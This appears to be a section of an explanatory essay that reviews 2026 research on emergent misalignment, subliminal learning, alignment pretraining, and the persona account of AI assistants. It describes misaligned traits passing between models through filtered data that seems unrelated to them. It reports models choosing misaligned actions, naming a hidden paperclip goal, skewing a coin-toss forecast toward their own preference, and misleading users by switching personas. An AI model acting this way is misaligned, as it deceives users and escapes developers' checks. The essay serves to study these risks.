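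The effect is also less reliable than the first reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares secure and insecure code as training data for 12 open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both among the largest, became more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run, and the other seven showed no such effect, though one of them was run only once. In the benchmark of eight models, the two newest were the least susceptible, but there was no consistent trend with age.

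*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment closer to distillation. The researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences, had it write about itself, and trained the original GPT-4.1 on that text. The student became misaligned at a slightly higher rate than its teacher, mostly when acting as an agent. Training on self-descriptions by the ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. But the misaligned model's self-descriptions were visibly different, so the student may have learned from an open description of a bad character rather than from a signal hidden in the text.

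Developers may be able to catch some of these problems before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI reads a dataset and estimates how likely the data is to cause each kind of misalignment. Its forecasts were well above chance in accuracy, and removing the examples it flagged from UltraChat, a real training set, usually improved the resulting models' multiple-choice answers. The benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

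### Can a list of numbers carry a preference?

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Checking the text wouldn't help in such a case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told that it loves cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A student model, which never sees the instruction, learns to imitate the lists and afterwards is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the original traits also included a tendency towards misalignment. The original design used a second student, trained on data from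 a model without the trait, as a control.

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J describe how the outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

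δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the two models have moved in similar directions, take the product of their changes:

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. If Δ made the teacher express a preference for cats more often, the student's step does the same to the student or has no effect, as long as the changes are small. If the teacher and student start from different weights, their outputs differ for many unrelated reasons, and the argument no longer works.

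*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network, in which a preference for cats happens to slightly shift the numbers it generates. A student with the same internal structure can recover the same preference from that shift, so the teacher doesn't need to be trying to send a message.

In amplification and distillation, each new model may well start from the same pretrained weights as the assistant it imitates, and the theorem applies when it does. If the assistant favours a certain contractor, the new model might too, even if developers delete every answer that mentions contractors from its training data.

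### Do the starting weights have to match?

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by a number called the rank. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the base model answered "wolf" 8.9 per cent of the time. A student model whose teacher favoured wolves did so 50.4 per cent of the time at rank 32, but only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The rank-32 student's figure fell to 12.9 per cent without the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

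By contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in small models from the Pythia family when they trained all the weights. They also varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data and the model's design. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did and, in those cases, the median gain over the matched control.

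| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the students also got worse at modelling language.

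Much of the effect in Pythia comes from how often each number appears in the teacher's lists, an even simpler explanation than the theorem. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer. In the OLMo models, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, and earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers nearly eliminated the effect. How the trait transfers therefore seems to depend on the model.

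They also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included them as possible next words. Most of the transfer disappeared when they excluded animal names from a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely words.

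Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a version of Qwen3.6 learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy and then answered unrelated questions. A student with the same base model trained on those answers and reached 59.8 per cent in the best set-up, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A control student, trained on the base model's answers, stayed at the base model's level. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control's 9.3. Using a different base model in each round of amplification might reduce this kind of inheritance, though the experiments with bears suggest it wouldn't always prevent it.

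A student's behaviour may also understate what the data contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from its output, even when fine-tuning on that output barely changes a Llama-3 student. A learner that was better at inferring why its teacher wrote as it did might learn more from the same data, though this is a conjecture. That kind of inference matters most for whether imitation leads to a model of the assistant's goals.

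Outsiders can't repeat all of the original work because OpenAI has withdrawn the service that Cloud and colleagues used to fine-tune its GPT-4 models. Those models were among the ones in which they had found the effect most reliably. The reproduction study used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B instead.

### Teaching a model how AIs behave

Before any fine-tuning, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about AIs, including novels about murderous computers and research on deceptive AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how a model behaves when asked to act as an AI assistant. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The third was trained on ordinary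 text plus synthetic documents describing AIs behaving badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus synthetic documents describing AIs behaving well. The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

Each test question presents a situation and two possible actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The figures are the percentages of misaligned choices before any further training.

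| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column, with about 2,800 documents per question, so the models may have partly remembered the answers. None of the documents covered the textbook questions. The benefit of the good examples carried over to those questions, but the harm from the bad ones didn't.

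All four models then received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. Bad examples added late in pretraining, however, caused a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

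The evidence that good examples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that stories about bad AIs are self-fulfilling. But each condition had only one training run, two-choice questions are very different from real decisions, and the assistants had none of the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning. The good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

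*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar attempt to introduce a desired character from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of that character's values and an ordinary model scored 49.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after further training connected the character with the assistant. Testing a base model may therefore miss what the model has learned about AIs.

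These results bear on what a model predicts when it gives a high probability to the author being an AI. Its predictions of how AIs behave depend partly on what people have written about them, and the same would be true of a learner that imitates AI-assisted answers. Again, a plain explanation is that a model trained on thousands of documents in which AIs accept being shut down will give a higher probability to an AI accepting it, just as it would learn from other documents that lighthouse keepers get up early.

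### How much text do AIs already write?

A model can learn from AI-written text even if its developers don't run amplification. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for errors in AI-text detection, they estimate that 24 per cent of pages in the latest collection contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6 per cent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 per cent on the least connected.

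Training sets show the same change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) estimates the probability that text in FineWeb and Nemotron, two collections of web text used for pretraining, was written by AI. The estimate was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards.

The earlier calculation about authors assumed that AIs write between 0.1 and 10 per cent of research reports. If they wrote 24 per cent, and were ten times as likely as humans to produce a particular opening, the probability of an AI author would be about 76 per cent. But the web figure counts pages, including those that a person wrote and an AI only edited, and developers don't train on every page. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the AIs were misaligned, which the earlier calculation depended on too.

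### Is an assistant still a predictor?

A model trained only to predict text fits Hubinger and colleagues' description of a predictor fairly well. The assistants of 2026 have had much more training, a lot of it reinforcement learning that rewards useful or correct answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue that Hubinger and colleagues' description still explains most of what these assistants do. They say pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly deal with that character, whose goals may differ from those of the network that simulates it.

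The account treats fine-tuning as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to leave a certain kind of security hole. Three answers with such a hole make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the user asked for insecure code, however, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the answers are no longer evidence of malice. Consistent with this, experiments found that fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment when the prompts asked for it. Someone distilling an assistant with known faults could likewise label the faults as requested behaviour.

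Marks and colleagues also wrote the opening of a response about hiding a secret goal and had Claude Opus 4 continue it. The continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of runaway AIs in thought experiments. The model seems much more likely to have picked up that goal from its pretraining text than from being rewarded for it during training as an assistant.

But one of their experiments is difficult to reconcile with pure prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given text in which a coin toss would decide its next task, a harmless probability problem for heads or a plan to poison a city's water for tails. When it continued the user's sentence announcing the result, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. If the coin were fair, the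 assistant's forecast in the first example would have an average log loss of about 3.2 bits (counting only those two answers), compared with one bit for a 50-50 forecast.

Here the Assistant's preferences affected a prediction that wasn't about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, the model may have learned to tell stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the network itself may have acquired preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Whichever is right, people who use such a model to forecast the results of their choices can't assume it is neutral, even if no agent inside it is scheming.

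A model could also mislead users without simulating a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the user would still be misled. Studying each character's honesty wouldn't reveal this fault, because it would be in the mechanism that selects between them.

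Reinforcement learning might also produce goals that don't belong to any character. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on text, so they can't have learned to pursue a win by imitating an author. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind would give non-character goals more chance to develop. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression was that the persona account had not become a worse guide in that time, but they consider it plausible that it will become one.

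Some measurements support continuity between pretraining and the finished model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted early in the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3, could still steer the model after all its later training, including reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In another comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 per cent of the features in a fully trained model were new. But they warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for current tools to find. The word "selection" may also suggest too fixed a set of characters, because an assistant that can examine its own past behaviour could come to describe itself in ways no earlier author had written.

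How well the predictor picture fits also depends on how people use the model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem. In that setting, it still makes sense to ask who probably wrote the document, and the answer could be a misaligned AI. In an ordinary conversation, the Assistant answers the same request. Telling it that the year is 1990 or that a careful human is writing may change the answer's style while the judgement behind it remains the Assistant's.
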